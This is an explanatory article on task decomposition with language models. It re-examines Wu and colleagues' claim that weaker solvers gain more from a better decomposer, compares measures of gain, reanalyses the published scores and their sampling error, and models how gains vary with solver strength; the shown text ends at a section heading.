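# Why weaker language-model solvers may gain more from task decomposition, and the capacity limits that may explain it

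## What are a decomposer and a solver?

Task decomposition means splitting a hard question into easier ones, answering those, and using the results to build the final answer. Two different large language models (programs, such as GPT-4, that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it) can divide this work. The decomposer splits the question into subquestions, and the solver answers them and gives the final answer.

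Using separate models can save money, because a small, cheap one can split the problem while a large one answers it. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, reported that weaker solvers gain more from a better decomposer, and suggested that a weak solver may be unable to make full use of good subquestions. The suggestion fits the finding poorly, because a solver that cannot use good subquestions ought to gain little from them. To resolve this, we first need to define a few terms, especially "gain" and "weaker".

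### One question carried through

Wu and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with the question "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" The decomposer receives the question and an instruction to break it into at most three subquestions, or to reply that it needs no splitting. It returns three subquestions: "How old is Messi?", "How old is Ronaldo?" and "Who is older?" Writing this list takes no knowledge of football, because the decomposer only has to recognize that the question compares two ages.

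The solver then receives the original question and the list. It has to recall that Messi is 39 and Ronaldo 41 (as of December 2026), keep track of which age belongs to which man, and compare the two. The solver therefore combines the parts as well as answering them, and a wrong age can make the final comparison wrong. This method is called two-stage, while giving the question directly to the solver is called single-stage.

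People or ordinary programs can do the splitting instead of a language model, and a program can also do some of the answering. Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, had people split 50 questions from each of eight datasets and passed arithmetic and comparisons to a calculator program. The language model would then supply the two ages, and the calculator would pick the larger. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), an ordinary program does the splitting. It supplies the frame of each operation, so the model no longer has to compose a complete operation.

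### Fixed plans, interactive plans and chains of thought

A decomposer can write the whole list of subquestions about Messi and Ronaldo before the solver has answered anything, because neither age depends on the other. Some questions, though, have parts that depend on earlier answers. To find out when the longest bridge in the world opened, a solver first needs to know which bridge that is. In a fixed decomposition, the decomposer still writes both subquestions at the start, and the solver has to use its first answer to fill in the bridge's name in the second. In an interactive decomposition, the decomposer writes the second subquestion after the solver has named the bridge, and includes the name in it. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds decomposition-first and interleaved, while the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls them proactive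 and progressive.

An interactive plan can react to what the solver finds, but it uses more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Wu and colleagues compared fixed and interactive plans, using GPT-3.5-turbo as both decomposer and solver. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each join two simpler ones, the fixed plan scored 54.4 percent and the interactive plan 53.6, a difference of one question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 65.1 and 62.9. The interactive plan used about four times as many tokens on Bamboogle and more than twice as many on GSM8K. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey, reports that research on models acting in unpredictable environments has moved towards interleaved planning, because a plan made at the start may no longer hold a few steps later. But it also cites a test on well-defined data tasks in which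 a full plan, revised only on demand, matched step-by-step planning with between a third and a half of the tokens.

Fixed plans also make it easier to compare solvers. Every solver can get the same list of subquestions, so any difference in score comes from the solvers. In an interactive process, a weak solver's early mistakes shape later subquestions, so weak and strong solvers end up with different lists.

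Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. One model writes all the steps in a single answer, with no handover: Messi is 39, Ronaldo is 41, 41 is more than 39, so Ronaldo is older. The steps are much the same as before, but there is no separate list that a researcher could inspect, improve or send to another model. Liu and colleagues distinguish implicit methods such as chain of thought, which use one call to a model, from explicit methods, which use several.

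Wei's team got models to produce these chains by putting worked examples in the prompt. Some newer models don't need them. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* describes how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, led DeepSeek-R1 to produce long chains by itself. This makes results from different years harder to compare, because a reasoning model may already do a good deal of splitting within a "single-stage" answer, leaving less for a separate decomposer to add.

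### Where the arrangement came from

Splitting work between a planner and a worker predates language models. Chen and colleagues trace it to feudal reinforcement learning, in which a manager program sets sub-goals for worker programs. In question answering, researchers were training models to split questions in the late 2010s, though this often required specially labelled data.

Prompting removed much of that need. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) gave one model two prompts in turn. The first contained examples of splitting a problem into subquestions. The second contained examples of solving, followed by the subquestions answered so far and the next one to answer. The original problem was the final question. In one test, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. The examples in the prompt used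 lists of two or three words. On lists of twelve, least-to-most prompting got 74.0 percent right, compared with 31.8 percent for chain-of-thought prompting.

Press and colleagues introduced self-ask in the same year, making the process interactive. Wu and colleagues describe the method as adding the line "Are follow-up questions needed here?" to the question, after which the model keeps writing and answering follow-ups until it needs no more.

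*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "decomposer" in its present sense. Its decomposer writes one subquestion at a time, based on the answers so far, and sends each to a "sub-task handler" with its own prompt. A handler can be a language model, a further decomposition, or a conventional tool such as a search engine. The paper compares this design to a program that calls functions from a library, where an engineer can replace one function without changing the others.

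Once the prompts are separate, they can go to different models. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using separate models to generate and solve sub-problems as more practical and more widely used than designing both systems jointly. For example, in 2024 Wu's team trained a small model to imitate how a larger one splits questions, then gave the small model's subquestions to various solvers.

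### Two different gains

"Gain" can refer to two quantities. The gain from dividing is a solver's two-stage accuracy, with the question split into subquestions, minus its single-stage accuracy. The gain from a better decomposer is the change in the same solver's accuracy when a good decomposer replaces a poor one. Both involve subquestions and a solver, and both are measured in percentage points, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

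They can move in opposite directions. The scores below are invented.

| Solver | Single-stage | Two-stage, poor decomposer | Two-stage, good decomposer | Gain from dividing (good decomposer) | Gain from a better decomposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 12% | 26% | +6 | +14 |
| Middle | 40% | 44% | 54% | +14 | +10 |
| Strong | 60% | 76% | 82% | +22 | +6 |

Here stronger solvers gain more from decomposition but less from a better decomposer. Most of this pattern comes from the weak solver. Poor subquestions mislead it, and it scores 8 points lower than when it answers directly. Good subquestions raise it only slightly above its direct-answer score, but replacing poor subquestions with good ones still helps it a lot because it also recovers those 8 points. Poor subquestions harm the strong solver less, so it has less to recover.

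For any solver, the gain from dividing with the good decomposer equals the gain from dividing with the poor one plus the gain from a better decomposer. In the weak solver's row, 6 = −8 + 14. The gain from a better decomposer is calculated without the single-stage score, so a large value can mean that good subquestions help, that poor ones do harm, or both. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the scores with the single-stage score.

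Wu and colleagues' claim is about the gain from a better decomposer. *SCOPE* (2026) has a similar finding about the gain from dividing a task at all. It turns written policies into small checks that a model can answer one by one, and reports that its advantage over direct prompting widens as the solver weakens.

### Three ways to state a gain

Suppose a solver's accuracy rises from 40 to 60 percent. The simplest measure of the gain is the difference, 20 percentage points. Another is the share of errors removed. The solver used to miss 60 questions in a hundred and now misses 40, so a third of its errors are gone. For accuracy p₀ before and p₁ after, this share is (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

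The third uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. The log-odds are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405 at 40 percent and +0.405 at 60 percent, so the gain is 0.81. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so gains are not compressed near 0 or 100 percent accuracy.

Put two more invented solvers beside this one, and the choice of measure decides which of them gained most.

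| Solver | Before | After | Percentage points | Share of errors removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 15% | 10 | 11% | **1.21** |
| Middle | 40% | 60% | **20** | 33% | 0.81 |
| Strong | 80% | 88% | 8 | **40%** | 0.61 |

A different solver gains the most on each measure, and the last two measures rank the solvers in opposite orders. In this table, weaker solvers gain more when gains are measured in log-odds, but not when they are measured in errors removed.

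The case for log-odds rests on a model of test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treats accuracy as σ(α(C − D)), where C is a model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is a constant for that test, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Taking the log-odds of accuracy gives α(C − D). If splitting a question lowers its difficulty by a fixed amount, every solver then gains the same log-odds whatever its starting score, while the gains in percentage points differ. Ho's team assumed the S-curve for simplicity, and some benchmarks fit it badly. Log-odds also change a lot with small changes in score near 0 or 100 percent. On a test of 125 questions, going from one right answer to two adds 0.70, about as much as going from 50 to 67 percent.

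The same problem arises in memory research. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, describe an experiment in which people study a list of words more or less thoroughly and recall it after a short or a long delay. The longer delay lowers the recall rate by 0.16 after thorough study and by 0.30 after light study. This difference does not show that memories faded faster after light study. The delay may have weakened memories equally in both groups, because recall does not rise in a straight line with memory strength. Likewise, a larger rise in a weak solver's score does not by itself show how well that solver uses subquestions.

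Patel and colleagues report that decomposition corrected more than 60 percent of the errors their models had made on the original questions. That figure includes only corrected errors, whereas the formula above also subtracts any questions that the solver answered correctly before the split and got wrong after it. The formula can therefore give a lower figure for the same experiment.

### What "weaker" can mean

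Some studies rank solvers by size, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training. Liu and colleagues compare versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Companies often don't publish these counts, in which case researchers have to use product tier as a proxy for size. *SCOPE*, for example, uses the "mini" and "nano" versions of GPT-5.4 as its weaker solvers. Wu's team ranks Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differ in generation and training as well as size.

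A model's size and age are rough guides to its ability. Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of GPT-4o-mini, the small model in its family, at 1.66, slightly above the 1.60 of the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Accuracy also doesn't always rise with size within one family. In *Decompose, Don't Expand*, five models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters scored 67, 78, 67, 78 and 89 percent on naming shapes from descriptions. The task had only nine items, so each score differs from the next by one answer.

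The remaining option is to call a solver weak if its baseline accuracy, meaning its score on the task before the change under study, is low. This definition is the closest fit for a claim about ability. But the gain is measured by subtracting the same baseline, so a solver that scores low by bad luck will look weak and then appear to improve.

Ranking solvers by size or by baseline accuracy can lead to different conclusions about whether weaker ones gain more. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) tests models on questions about system administration, comparing a planning agent, which works in a loop with tools, against a baseline that gives the model all the context at once. The gains therefore reflect tools as well as planning. With the agent, Ministral 3 (14 billion parameters) rose from 43 to 88 percent, Gemma 4 E4B from 57 to 79, and Qwen 3.5 (9 billion) from 72 to 83, while Llama 3.1 (8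 billion) fell from 34 to 11. Ministral, the largest model, gained most, and the paper concludes that such pipelines favour capable models. But Ministral also had the second-lowest baseline, and among the three models that improved, gains shrank as baseline accuracy rose, from 45 points to 22 to 11. Llama had the lowest baseline and is also the oldest of the four, so its loss could reflect low ability on the task or an older generation's trouble with tools.

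## What did the study that made the claim measure?

Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in cost, so they asked which half of the work, decomposing or solving, a small, cheap model could take over from a large one. The claim about weaker solvers takes up two sentences and a table caption, and comes from a side test that paired their trained decomposer with three solvers. These solvers are now old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were OpenAI's main commercial models in 2023, and Vicuna-13B is an open chatbot from the same year with 13 billion parameters.

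### How the team trained a small decomposer

Distillation means training a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The team asked GPT-3.5, the teacher, to split each training question into at most three subquestions without answering them, and then trained Vicuna-13B, the student, to write the same subquestions. They chose three as the limit because two, four and no limit each gave lower scores.

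The team also trained a version of the decomposer on filtered data. GPT-3.5 tried to solve each training question using its own subquestions, and the team discarded every example where its final answer was wrong. They assumed that good subquestions lead to right answers more often than bad ones. The claim about weaker solvers is about the gain from replacing untrained Vicuna with this filtered decomposer.

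The team tested on three benchmarks. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 human-written problems that require no more than early algebra. DROP asks questions about a passage, such as a report of a football game, and they often involve counting or arithmetic. DROP's F1 score gives partial credit to an answer that shares some words with the correct one. Bamboogle contains the 125 two-part questions described earlier.

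In one GSM8K problem, a poor decomposition leads to the wrong answer. Mark edits 1,000 sentences a week, half for each of two publishers. Publisher A pays 5 cents a sentence and Publisher B pays twice as much. GPT-3.5 generated subquestions about how many sentences Mark edits for each publisher and how much B pays per sentence, which lead to 500 × 5 + 500 × 10 = 7,500 cents. Plain Vicuna generated subquestions about what each publisher would pay for 1,000 sentences. A solver that follows those gets 15,000 cents, twice the right answer. After training, Vicuna generated almost the same subquestions as GPT-3.5.

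### Decomposing was easier to teach than solving

GPT-3.5 scored 67.0 on GSM8K and 55.2 on DROP when it used subquestions from the unfiltered student decomposer, compared with 65.1 and 55.7 when it wrote its own. With the filtered decomposer, it scored 67.8 and 58.0. The student cut the estimated cost of decomposing by more than 90 percent.

Training Vicuna to imitate GPT-3.5 as a solver worked much less well. Given GPT-3.5's subquestions, the student solver scored 49.0 on GSM8K, well short of its teacher. On DROP it scored 13.4, below the 21.3 that Vicuna scored without this training. The student solvers also transferred badly. On DROP, a solver trained on GSM8K scored 8.0, while a decomposer trained on GSM8K came within five points of GPT-3.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that solving depends on a large store of knowledge, which is hard to fit into a small model, whereas decomposing depends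 on more general strategies.

Part of the gap came from how the team trained the solvers. The training examples included answers to the subquestions as well as the final answer, and the student solvers sometimes gave a subquestion's answer instead of the final one. When the team left out the subquestion answers, the student's DROP score rose from 13.4 to 53.2, within three points of GPT-3.5. The same change lowered its GSM8K score from 49.0 to 5.5, presumably because arithmetic problems need written steps.

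The amount of training data matters too. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports 81.5 percent on GSM8K for models of 1.3 billion parameters, after training on many synthetic problems. Small models can learn to solve such problems, although Wu and colleagues did not achieve this with GSM8K's 7,500 training examples.

Decomposition is not always easy to distil either. In *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models*, Tarasov and Shridhar (2024) trained much smaller decomposers of at most 345 million parameters on subquestions from ChatGPT. With their best method, several solvers averaged about 29 percent on GSM8K, compared with 43 percent when ChatGPT wrote the subquestions.

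Wu and colleagues also give an example in which subquestions confuse a solver. The problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs two bolts of blue and half that much white. Two of the three subquestions ask about the white fibre in almost the same words. The solver correctly found two bolts of blue and one of white, then recalculated the white as two, got a total of four, and gave a final answer of 12. A failure to use subquestions might look like this, but this solver was a Vicuna model with extra training on subquestion answers, and the claim about weaker solvers concerns plain Vicuna.

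### The scores behind the claim

The test with three solvers gave the following results. The last column, calculated from the others, is the gain from replacing plain Vicuna with the filtered decomposer.

| Benchmark | Solver | Plain Vicuna decomposer | GPT-3.5 decomposer | Filtered decomposer | Gain from a better decomposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vicuna-13B | 29.5 | 28.0 | 31.5 | +2.0 |
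| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 66.0 | 66.5 | **+9.5** |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | +3.0 |
| DROP | Vicuna-13B | 26.56 | 33.78 | 33.38 | +6.8 |
| DROP | GPT-3.5 | 47.31 | 59.38 | 61.94 | **+14.6** |
| DROP | GPT-4 | 79.40 | 77.60 | 81.02 | +1.6 |

GPT-3.5, the middle solver, gains most on both benchmarks, although the caption to these scores reads "Weaker solvers receive more gain". The weaker solver gains more in three of the six possible comparisons: GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 on both benchmarks, and Vicuna against GPT-4 on DROP. Vicuna does not gain more than GPT-3.5 on either benchmark, or more than GPT-4 on GSM8K.

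Other measures of gain do not rescue the claim. On GSM8K the log-odds rise by about 0.09 for Vicuna, 0.40 for GPT-3.5 and 0.34 for GPT-4. The better decomposer removes 3 percent of Vicuna's errors, 22 percent of GPT-3.5's and 26 percent of GPT-4's. Vicuna comes last on both measures, as it does in percentage points. (DROP's partial credit makes its scores unsuitable for log-odds, which assume that each answer is either right or wrong.)

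GPT-3.5 may have had an advantage in this test because it wrote the subquestions that the student learned from, and the filter kept only those that GPT-3.5 had used successfully. The filter cannot explain much of GPT-3.5's gain, because it scored 9.0 and 12.1 points higher with its own unfiltered subquestions than with plain Vicuna's. But GPT-3.5 may still work best with subquestions written in its own style, and the test used no other model as a teacher.

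### An earlier passage in the paper points the other way

Before the test with three solvers, Wu and colleagues compared Vicuna and GPT-3.5 as solvers in their main experiment. The next table lists those results with related scores from elsewhere in the paper. It includes single-stage scores, which the test with three solvers lacks, but no GPT-4 scores.

| Benchmark | Solver | Single-stage | Plain Vicuna decomposer | GPT-3.5 decomposer | Filtered decomposer | Gain from a better decomposer |
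|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vicuna-13B | 9.40 | 28.51 | 28.13 | 28.35 | −0.2 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 20.32 | 62.93 | 65.13 | 67.78 | +4.9 |
| DROP | Vicuna-13B | 26.68 | 20.90 | 21.29 | 26.63 | +5.7 |
| DROP | GPT-3.5 | 46.51 | 47.13 | 55.73 | 57.97 | +10.8 |
| Bamboogle | Vicuna-13B | 33.6 | 29.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 | +3.2 |
| Bamboogle | GPT-3.5 | – | 48.8 | 54.4 | 52.0 | +3.2 |

When plain Vicuna replaced GPT-3.5 as the decomposer, the GPT-3.5 solver lost 2.2 points on GSM8K and 8.6 on DROP, while the Vicuna solver gained 0.4 on GSM8K and lost 0.4 on DROP. Wu and colleagues concluded that a poor decomposer hurts a more powerful solver more. They suggested that on GSM8K, Vicuna was "too erroneous to harness the improvement from the decomposition".

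A solver that loses more when a worse decomposer replaces a better one also gains more when the swap is reversed. So this passage implies that stronger solvers gain more from a better decomposer, while the later one says that weaker solvers do. Neither statement fits all three solvers. GPT-4, the strongest, gained only 2.0 points on GSM8K and lost 1.8 on DROP when GPT-3.5 replaced plain Vicuna as the decomposer.

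### What the capacity hypothesis predicts

Wu and colleagues attribute both findings to a limit in the weak solver. In the later passage, they propose that the solver may be "incapable of fully utilizing the benefits of the decomposition". This proposal, the capacity hypothesis, is close to their earlier explanation of Vicuna's errors.

Suppose better subquestions would add B points to the score of a solver that used them fully, and a particular solver gets a fraction u of this benefit, so that it gains u × B points. If B is 10 for both solvers, a weak solver with u = 0.2 gains 2 points and a strong one with u = 0.8 gains 8. The hypothesis on its own therefore predicts that stronger solvers gain more, which agrees with the earlier passage but contradicts the finding that the hypothesis was meant to explain.

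One can reword the hypothesis to fit. Perhaps a strong solver can ignore useless subquestions or work out its own, while a weak solver depends on the ones it is given. In Mark's case, a strong solver might notice that each publisher gets only 500 sentences and disregard the misleading subquestions. Weak solvers would then gain more from better subquestions. But Wu and colleagues wrote about an inability to benefit from decomposition, which is different from an inability to cope with bad decompositions. The reworded hypothesis also predicts the largest gain for Vicuna, which GPT-3.5 beat on both benchmarks.

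The team may also have written "more" where they meant "less". The explanation would then follow, and the sentence would agree with the earlier passage. But the caption repeats the word, and GPT-4's small gains fit the claim as written.

The capacity hypothesis could still explain Vicuna's small gain on GSM8K, but not GPT-4's, because GPT-4 should be the solver best able to use good subquestions. The simplest possible explanation for GPT-4's small gain is that it had little room to improve. It already answered 88.5 percent of the GSM8K questions correctly with plain Vicuna's subquestions. A few of the remaining 11.5 points may be impossible for any solver to gain, since *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* says that up to 2 percent of the problems may contain serious errors. If limited capacity holds back the weakest solver and limited room to improve holds back the strongest,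 the middle solver would gain the most.

### Dividing the question often made Vicuna worse

The single-stage scores show that, on DROP, the better decomposer only recovered what Vicuna had lost by using its own subquestions. Vicuna scored 26.7 when it answered directly, 20.9 with its own subquestions, and 26.6 with those from the filtered decomposer. Its gain from dividing is therefore −0.1, a loss of 5.8 with poor subquestions and a gain of 5.7 from better ones.

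The pattern was the same on Bamboogle. Vicuna scored 33.6 when answering directly, 29.6 with its own subquestions and 32.8 with the filtered decomposer. These differences are small, since one question is worth 0.8 points. Mistral-7B, another small open model, scored 40.0 directly, 38.4 with its own subquestions and 40.0 with GPT-3.5's.

On DROP, by contrast, plain Vicuna's subquestions left GPT-3.5 about where it started (47.1 compared with 46.5), and the filtered decomposer raised its score to 58.0. Nearly all of its gain from a better decomposer was therefore an improvement on answering directly. These results favor using the best decomposer available with GPT-3.5 on DROP, whereas Vicuna would do just as well without decomposition.

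On GSM8K, dividing questions seems to have roughly tripled both solvers' scores. Vicuna rose from 9.4 to 28.5 and GPT-3.5 from 20.3 to 65.1, each using its own subquestions. But much of this gain may have come from writing out the working. Wu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5's direct answers cost about a sixtieth as much as its answers to divided questions, so it must have written very little before giving a result. Chain-of-thought prompting might have brought some of the same benefit.

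The costs also suggest that Vicuna wrote far more than GPT-3.5 when answering directly. Its direct answers on GSM8K cost about three times as much, even though the team priced its tokens at roughly a thirteenth of GPT-3.5's. This makes it risky to compare how much the two solvers gained from dividing problems on GSM8K. The gain from a better decomposer avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the scores for direct, single-stage answers.

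### How much of the pattern could be chance

In the test with three solvers, every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be if the sample had 200 questions, each worth half a point. Wu and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that some of the same scores come from a subset of GSM8K, but they do not give its size. With 200 questions, the gains of 2.0, 9.5 and 3.0 points would be 4, 19 and 6 questions.

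The GSM8K results alone cannot establish which solver gained most. The standard error of a score, which measures how far it is likely to vary by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p on n questions. With 200 questions, it is about 3.2 points for Vicuna, 3.5 for GPT-3.5 and 2.3 for GPT-4. A gain is the difference between two scores, so it combines their errors. If those errors were independent, GPT-3.5's gain of 9.5 points would have a standard error of about 4.8, and its 7.5-point lead over Vicuna's gain would have one of about 6.7. The solvers presumably saw the same questions with each decomposer, which would make the true standard errors smaller, but calculating how much smaller would require the results for each question.

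The smaller gains are unstable. When the team added one worked example to the decomposers' instructions, GPT-3.5's gain on GSM8K fell from 9.5 to 6.0 points and GPT-4's fell from 3.0 to zero. They did not report this variation with Vicuna as the solver.

The main experiment gives better evidence on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Its GSM8K scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,319, which Tarasov and Shridhar give as the size of the full test set. When the filtered decomposer replaced plain Vicuna as the decomposer, GPT-3.5 got 64 more questions right and Vicuna got two fewer. The difference between their gains is 5.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 if the scores are independent. On DROP, which has about 9,500 questions, the difference is 5.1 points and the standard error is only about 1. This is fairly good evidence that Vicuna, the weaker solver, gained less, at least in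 percentage points.

DROP scores also differ between the two experiments, probably by more than sampling error can explain. With GPT-3.5 as decomposer and Vicuna as solver, the score is 21.3 in the main experiment and 33.8 in the test with three solvers. If the three-solver test also used 200 DROP questions, the 12.5-point gap would be about four standard errors. The settings may therefore have differed, but Wu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. This matters for the capacity hypothesis because it leaves unclear whether Vicuna can use better subquestions. Replacing plain Vicuna with GPT-3.5 as the decomposer raises the Vicuna solver's score by only 0.4 points in the main experiment, but by 7.2 points in the three-solver test.

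Even with perfect measurements, three solvers would be weak evidence for a general rule, because differences in their training could also affect how well each one follows a list of subquestions.

### What happened to the claim afterwards

Wu and colleagues posted the paper in February 2024 and revised it in October and November, when it appeared in the proceedings of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. The published version keeps the caption and both explanations. Neither the preprint's public record nor Wu and colleagues' page on Apple's research site lists a correction.

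Later experiments have measured related gains with other models. In *SCOPE*, five open models used decompositions developed with a different solver, GPT-5.4-nano. Each model's average accuracy was 13 to 22 points higher than when it did the tasks undivided. Liu and colleagues tested every pairing of three decomposer sizes with three solver sizes from a single model family, which removes some of the differences between Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

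## How should gains be expected to vary with solver strength?

In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5, the middle solver in strength, gained the most from a better decomposer. The weakest solver may have gained less because of a limit specific to it, but the middle solver can also gain the most when no solver has a special limit. The expected ranking of gains depends on how a better decomposition changes a question, and different reasonable assumptions about that change lead to different rankings of the same solvers.

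Weaker solvers would always gain more if good subquestions removed the same share of every solver's errors. If that share were a quarter, a solver with 20 percent accuracy would gain 20 points and one with 80 percent would gain 5. Similarly, according to *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* (Wang, Boissel and Nony, 2009), doctors generally accept that a treatment cuts every patient's risk by the same proportion, so patients at the highest risk benefit most. Wang and colleagues found no theory behind this assumption and derived an alternative from standard dose-response equations. In their alternative, the odds ratio is constant and patients at moderate risk benefit most.

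### A fixed shift in log-odds

A constant odds ratio is the same thing as a fixed shift in log-odds. Let x be a solver's ability minus the task's difficulty, and let s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) be the logistic function, so that s(x) is the solver's accuracy. If a decomposition makes the task easier by d, the accuracy becomes s(x + d), and the gain is

G(x) = s(x + d) − s(x).

The curve s is steepest at x = 0, where accuracy is 50 percent, and flattens equally on both sides. The gain is therefore largest when the starting point and the end point lie equally far from zero, which happens at x = −d/2. (The derivative of G is s′(x + d) − s′(x), where s′ = s(1 − s), and it equals zero only there.)

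With d = 1, the solver that gains most goes from 38 to 62 percent, a gain of 24.5 points. A solver that starts at 5 percent gains 7.5 points, and one that starts at 88 percent gains 7.2. With a larger shift, the solver that gains most is weaker. It starts at 27 percent when d = 2 and at 18 percent when d = 3.

The ranking also depends on the test. The next table applies the same shift of d = 1 to three invented solvers, with abilities of −1, 0 and 1, on an easy, a medium and a hard test (difficulties −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5).

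| Test | Weak solver | Middle solver | Strong solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.2 → 81.8 (**+19.5**) | 81.8 → 92.4 (+10.7) | 92.4 → 97.1 (+4.7) |
| Medium | 18.2 → 37.8 (+19.5) | 37.8 → 62.2 (**+24.5**) | 62.2 → 81.8 (+19.5) |
| Hard | 2.9 → 7.6 (+4.7) | 7.6 → 18.2 (+10.7) | 18.2 → 37.8 (**+19.5**) |

The weak solver gains most on the easy test and the strong solver gains most on the hard one, even though the solvers and the help are the same in both. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether weaker solvers gain more only because one used harder questions.

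Real tests mix easy and hard questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies the logistic curve to single questions, giving each model one ability and each question one difficulty. Accuracy on a whole test is then the average of many such curves, which is flatter than any one of them. If the questions' difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5, the largest gain from a shift of d = 1 is about 18 points instead of 24.5, and it still occurs in the middle.

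### How well does a fixed shift describe real systems?

Coding agents provide a related test. Each agent consists of a language model inside a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools, prompts and retries. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treated an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part, which implies that a scaffold shifts every model's log-odds equally. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested this by adding a third part for each pairing of model and scaffold. If the shift were the same for every model, this third part would be zero.

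The pairing of model and scaffold had a small effect, but one clearly above zero. Among agents whose models and scaffolds both appeared in several combinations, it accounted for 5 percent of the variation in ability on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Bulut also predicted the scores of combinations left out of the calculation. Predictions in log-odds missed by 7.4 points on the first benchmark and 4.1 on the second, whereas predictions that added model and scaffold effects in percentage points missed by 13.7 and 12.1. This is good evidence that log-odds are the better scale for adding effects.

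This is weaker evidence that a scaffold helps every model equally. The pairing of model and scaffold accounts for a small share of the variation partly because the models differ so much from each other. The pairing effect looks more substantial next to the effect of the scaffold alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation was about 0.56 log-odds units between pairings and 0.92 between scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best score, 53 percent, in one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored 26 percent there and 38 to 39 percent in two others. Some of this variation comes from differences between runs or scaffold versions, which the data cannot separate from a real mismatch between model and scaffold. A simple average of each model's other scores also predicted left-out combinations about as well as the log-odds calculation did.

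A fixed shift in log-odds is therefore a sensible starting point, and departures from it need explaining. Medical statisticians use it in the same way. *Accounting for Heterogeneity in Relative Treatment Effects for Use in Cost-Effectiveness Models* models treatment effects in log-odds and reports that adding patients' baseline risk did not improve the fit. If a fixed shift fully described solvers' gains, their baseline accuracy would likewise not help predict those gains in log-odds.

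In Wu and colleagues' GSM8K scores, a shift of 0.4 comes close to the gains of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it predicts a gain of about 9 points for Vicuna, which gained only 2. Vicuna's small gain therefore needs another explanation, unless a large chance error lowered it.

### When only some decompositions are usable

The fixed shift treats every decomposition as the same amount of help. In practice a decomposer sometimes writes a good list and sometimes a misleading one, like the list that had Mark editing 1,000 sentences for each publisher. Let q be the probability that the list is usable, A the solver's chance of success with a usable list, and B its chance of success despite a bad one. Its two-stage accuracy is then

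qA + (1 − q)B.

If a better decomposer raises q from q₀ to q₁, the solver gains (q₁ − q₀)(A − B). For a given increase in q, the gain is therefore proportional to A − B, the amount by which a usable list improves that solver's chances.

If a usable list has k steps, the solver must get all of them right, and errors are independent, then A = rᵏ, where r is the solver's accuracy per step. B depends on how well the solver can manage without a usable list. For example, if a usable list has three steps and recovering from a bad list takes the equivalent of nine, then A = r³ and B = r⁹. The table shows the effect of a better decomposer that raises q from 0.4 to 0.9.

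| Solver | Per-step accuracy | A: usable list | B: bad list | Poor decomposer | Good decomposer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 12.5% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 11.3% | +6.2 |
| Middle | 80% | 51.2% | 13.4% | 28.5% | 47.4% | **+18.9** |
| Strong | 97% | 91.3% | 76.0% | 82.1% | 89.7% | +7.6 |

The weak solver gains little because it usually fails even with a good list. At 50 percent accuracy per step, it gets all three steps right one time in eight. The strong solver also gains little, since it already succeeds about three times in four with a bad list. The gain is largest at a per-step accuracy of about 83 percent, where the solver succeeds 58 percent of the time with a good list and 19 percent with a bad one.

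This weak solver follows subquestions and combines their answers well, but it answers the subquestions less accurately. A small gain for a weak solver is therefore not enough to support the capacity hypothesis.

The number of steps also matters. A solver with 80 percent per-step accuracy completes a ten-step list 11 percent of the time, while one with 97 percent accuracy completes it 74 percent of the time. Long lists would favour strong solvers if dividing a task more finely did not make each step easier. Because it does, r and k change together, and a decomposer has to trade one against the other.

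Assuming independence is also a simplification. Solvers sometimes repair an earlier mistake, which raises A above rᵏ, but they can also lose track of correct answers, which lowers A.

### What happens when the subquestions are bad?

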